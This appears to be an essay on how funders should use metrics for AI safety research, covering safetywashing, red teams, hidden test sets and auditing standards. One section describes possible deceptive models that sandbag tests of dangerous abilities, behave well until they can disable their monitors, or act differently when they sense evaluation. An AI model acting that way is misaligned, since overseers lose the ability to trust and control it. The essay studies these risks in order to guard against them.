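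NSF warned in its call that success on a fixed test set gives limited assurance in unfamiliar conditions. It asked for clear safety specifications, with evidence from analysis and experiments or from mathematical proof. SafeBench offered $250,000 for new benchmarks, so entrants created metrics instead of trying to score well on existing ones. That can produce more safety tests, but the judges faced the same difficulty as Schmidt's reviewers.

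### Safety scores that rise with general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely that score correlated with results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was high for many benchmarks, so a company could improve its scores on them by building a more capable model, without doing any safety research.

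Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, shows how this can happen. Suppose model A answers 60 percent of questions correctly and always reports 60 percent confidence, while model B answers 90 percent correctly and always reports 90 percent confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common metric, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better.

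- **Model A:** 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- **Model B:** 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

A funder using the Brier score would credit B with a large improvement, even though B's confidence matches its accuracy no better than A's does. Calibration error, which measures only that match, is zero for both. Ren and colleagues found the same difference in real models, whose Brier scores followed capability much more closely than their calibration errors did.

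When the correlation is high, a rising score is poor evidence that safety research caused the improvement. The property may still be important, because more capable models may really be safer in that respect. A low correlation is not enough to validate a benchmark, since a test that produced random numbers would also have one.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could get an excellent safety score and still be dangerous in use. Open Philanthropy's call describes two ways a future model might mislead its evaluators. It might "sandbag," deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities to avoid raising concern. Or it might behave well until it had enough power and autonomy to disable whoever was monitoring it.

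The call was for tests of whether a model can carry out such strategies, regardless of whether it does. An evaluator might tell a model to hide a skill and see whether other tests still reveal it. If the model cannot hide the skill when told to, it is less likely to be hiding one unasked. This gives a funder something to measure before the behavior appears, but a model that was already sandbagging could also fail this test on purpose.

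A good score can mislead even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Schmidt Sciences wants to know when models learn in training to pass evaluations instead of to be safe. Such a model can behave just like a safe one during training but differently in new conditions.

Schmidt Sciences also asks when models change their behavior because someone is evaluating them, and MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* lists measuring and reducing models' awareness of being evaluated among the team's work. DARPA did not face this problem when it tested speech recognizers.

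### What AI can do with a clear target

Choosing the right metric matters more as AI gets better at meeting whatever metric is set. ARIA's call cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model must write a program and prove that it meets the specification. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus/Rust and 27 percent in Lean.

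The experiment covered the easiest case for automation, in which people had already defined the failure and found a way to measure it. In such cases, funders may soon have little reason to pay people to raise the score. Funders would do more good by paying them to decide which failures to measure and to check whether the fixes work on larger models.

### The argument that metrics divert safety research

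The conference paper *Position*, by Sobhan Lotfi, Ava Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), argues that benchmarks served research on AI capabilities well but may mislead research on safety. The argument against mandated safety metrics needs three premises:

1. When money depends on a metric, researchers put more effort into what it measures.
2. Some of the most important safety properties have no valid metric.
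3. The extra effort comes largely at the expense of work on those properties.

If all three hold, a funder that demands a score could end up with less useful safety research than one that does not.

The evidence for the first premise is good, although the effect is often small. SRI replaced its whole text-reading system to suit DARPA's templates, but most teams adjusted a design they had already chosen. The NIH study found that moving scientists to a new subject is expensive. A metric attached to a small grant may change how researchers report their work more than it changes the work itself.

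For the second premise, *Position* contrasts whether a photograph contains a bird, which does not depend on who is asking, with whether a model is aligned, which depends on standards that people have to work out together and disagree about. Researchers have several conflicting definitions of alignment, and some reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all be met at once.

The contrast is too sharp. Translation has no single right answer either, and DARPA's judges ranked the same systems differently for adequacy and fluency. Some safety questions also have plain factual answers, such as whether an agent used a password without permission. The premise is strongest for broad claims, such as the claim that a model far more capable than its overseers will keep following their intentions in untested situations.

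The third premise has the least support. In the multitask model, a metric does harm when measured and unmeasured work compete for the same hours, but it can help when doing one makes the other easier. A researcher who builds a test for deception might discover a kind of deception that nobody had described. New money can also bring in new people without taking anyone away from existing work, as the farm machinery prizes seem to have done. Nobody has measured whether the harm or the benefit is larger in safety research.

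The argument therefore justifies caution about mandated metrics, but not a general ban. Most of the funders in the table have so far avoided the danger it describes, since none of their grant programs ranks all grantees by one required score.

### What gets through without a test

Programs without measurements have also failed. Language researchers in the 1970s and 1980s wrongly declared problems solved, and a published handwriting method did far worse on someone else's data. Safety researchers can make the same mistake. Developers may test a defense against only weak attacks, and users often like an explanation whether or not it is correct. Without a metric, a funder also depends on its reviewers, and *Position* acknowledges that reviewers in AI often disagree.

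*Position* says that if its argument is wrong, following its advice would result in "some inefficiency". That underestimates the possible harm in safety research. A bad translation method wastes a grant, but a bad safeguard may lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Under the paper's proposal, funders would still evaluate protected work. For a limited time, they would require it to show rigor, clarity or novelty, and they would check later what came of it. These criteria suit a researcher who is trying to define a problem, but a defense could meet all three and still fail against a determined attacker.

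A sensible rule is to base any required test on what a team claims, rather than require a test for every grant. If a team says its method stops a model from deceiving users, someone outside the team should try to get the treated model to deceive them. If a team is still working out what counts as deception, requiring a score would only push it to choose a definition too soon.

### Several metrics, kept separate

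A single safety metric is easy to satisfy in a useless way. A model that refuses every request will also refuse every dangerous one. Suppose a funder adds a second metric, the share of ordinary requests that the model answers properly, and compares three treatments:

| Treatment | Dangerous requests refused | Ordinary requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
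| Moderate filter | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Light filter | 78% | 98% | 88% |

The second metric shows which treatment is useless. But the light filter has a slightly better average than the moderate one, even though it lets through more than twice as many dangerous requests (22 percent against 10).

When a program uses several metrics, someone has to decide how much each one counts, and adding metrics can hide or postpone that decision. DARPA's lifelong learning program gave its five metrics no weights, so it had no agreed way to choose between teams. TrojAI multiplied two measures into one score, and an entry that did nothing would have outscored some real ones. Extra metrics also add little if they all rise with general capability.

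Funders should still use several metrics, but publish each score separately and set a minimum score on any metric that measures a failure they cannot accept. In the example, a funder that required at least 85 percent on dangerous requests would choose the moderate filter. Funders should also compare each safety score with what a model of similar general ability would get without the new method.

### Evaluators who do not answer to the grantees

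Competitors helped write several of DARPA's tests, and a team that tests its own defense has little reason to look for the attack that breaks it. ARIA will not let one organization serve as both red team and blue team. It has budgeted £2–3 million for the red team, or 10 to 15 percent of its £20 million call, which gives a rough idea of what serious outside testing costs.

Independent attackers often know less about the method they are testing. The people best able to attack a new safety method tend to work with its inventors, while an outsider may waste the week on obvious attacks. ARIA addresses this by letting the red team watch the blue teams build. But a single red team must attack three to five systems in the same week, and blue teams may learn to defend against its habits. A funder that can afford it should change the attackers from time to time, or let outsiders try as well.

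Independence also matters when funders choose projects. UK AISI assigns a research sponsor to help each shortlisted applicant, then keeps that sponsor off the final panel to prevent advocacy. But the Alignment Project's own team reviews the final reports, and it has some interest in finding that its grants succeeded. The project's coalition includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and each funder may score applications by its own criteria. Companies know a lot about where their models fail, but they should not have the deciding vote on research that could embarrass them.

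### Hidden tests with an expiry date

Hidden test sets seem to have kept the teams TrojAI funded from extracting the answers. AI agents make hidden tests more necessary because they can try so many versions of a submission. With 5,000 test examples and 5,000 submissions, the worst-case formula for a reused test allows a score to be overstated by 100 percentage points, so the score could be meaningless. Funders should limit the number of scored attempts and reserve one test set for a single final evaluation.

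Keeping a test secret does not help if the model can detect that it is being tested. Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from noticing that the test measures the wrong thing or that some of its answers are wrong. Replacing a test makes old and new scores hard to compare, and even TrojAI's frequent replacements fell behind the technology.

Funders could solve part of this problem by publishing each test when they retire it. Outsiders could then check the test's validity, and the funder could run a few old systems on the new test to link the two sets of scores. For tests of a model's behavior, a funder should also ask for evidence from ordinary use, where the model's inputs contain fewer signs of an evaluation.

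### New rules for new rounds

The AI Cyber Challenge dropped a rule that its organizers came to consider unfair, and ARIA resets its targets every eight weeks to keep up with what AI can prove. A safety funder that fixed its metrics for five years would probably spend the last three years measuring problems that had already been solved or replaced.

Yet researchers cannot plan around a funder that keeps changing its mind. ARIA had planned to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals for £18 million in funding, but it then withdrew the £18 million. After the Alignment Project's first round, UK AISI announced that applications for the next would open in the summer, but later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program was unlikely in 2026. Manso's model of exploration depends on a funder keeping its word after poor early results, and a researcher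 who expects the rules to change has good reason to choose quick, safe projects.

Most of the harm comes from changing the terms of work already under way. A funder can revise its metrics freely for the next round if it honors the old terms for existing grants and publishes its reasons. It should also be careful about who suggests the new rules. ARIA's blue teams propose their own targets, which makes use of what they know, but they may propose targets they expect to hit. ARIA staff have to approve each target, and the value of that check depends largely on whether they can recognize an easy one.

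### Money for work without a score

CIFAR supported neural network research for years without asking for scores, which helped make AlexNet's later win in an open contest possible. *Position* suggests using several review processes in parallel, such as one that rewards novelty and another that rewards performance, and accepting the best work from each. It also suggests deciding between some nearly equal proposals by lottery, since reviewers under time pressure tend to make the same mistakes.

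But nobody can reliably tell neglected good ideas from ideas that deserve neglect, as *Position* admits. Its examples are all ideas that eventually succeeded, and one counts against its thesis. The conference accepted the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, even though the paper did not claim to beat existing methods and a reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. A protected fund could also benefit the funder's friends, as outsiders suspected DARPA's early grants did.

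A funder can limit these risks with fixed terms, outside reviewers and a requirement to publish failures. The terms should be long, perhaps five years, because the evidence for tolerant funding comes from appointments of about that length. No study shows what share of a budget to protect, but programs that score everyone need a protected share most. The Alignment Project and the two philanthropies already fund much unscored work, so they would probably gain more by setting aside money for outsiders to test their grantees' claims.

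### Standards for auditors

Rules for auditing AI companies could lock in safety metrics for much longer than a grant lasts. *Position* warns that benchmark culture is already entering AI regulation, and that legal standards are far harder to revise than a research community's habits. Auditors need something definite to check, and existing benchmarks are the easiest to write into a standard. But Schmidt Sciences is still asking researchers what evidence would justify relying on a test in deciding whether to deploy a model, so a standard written now would come before the answer. If a standard named a benchmark that mostly tracks capability, companies could pass by building more capable models, and researchers who wanted their work used would have reason to pursue higher scores on the same benchmark. Standards should instead specify which failure to prevent and what kind of evidence is required,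 and list the specific tests in an annex that expires unless renewed.
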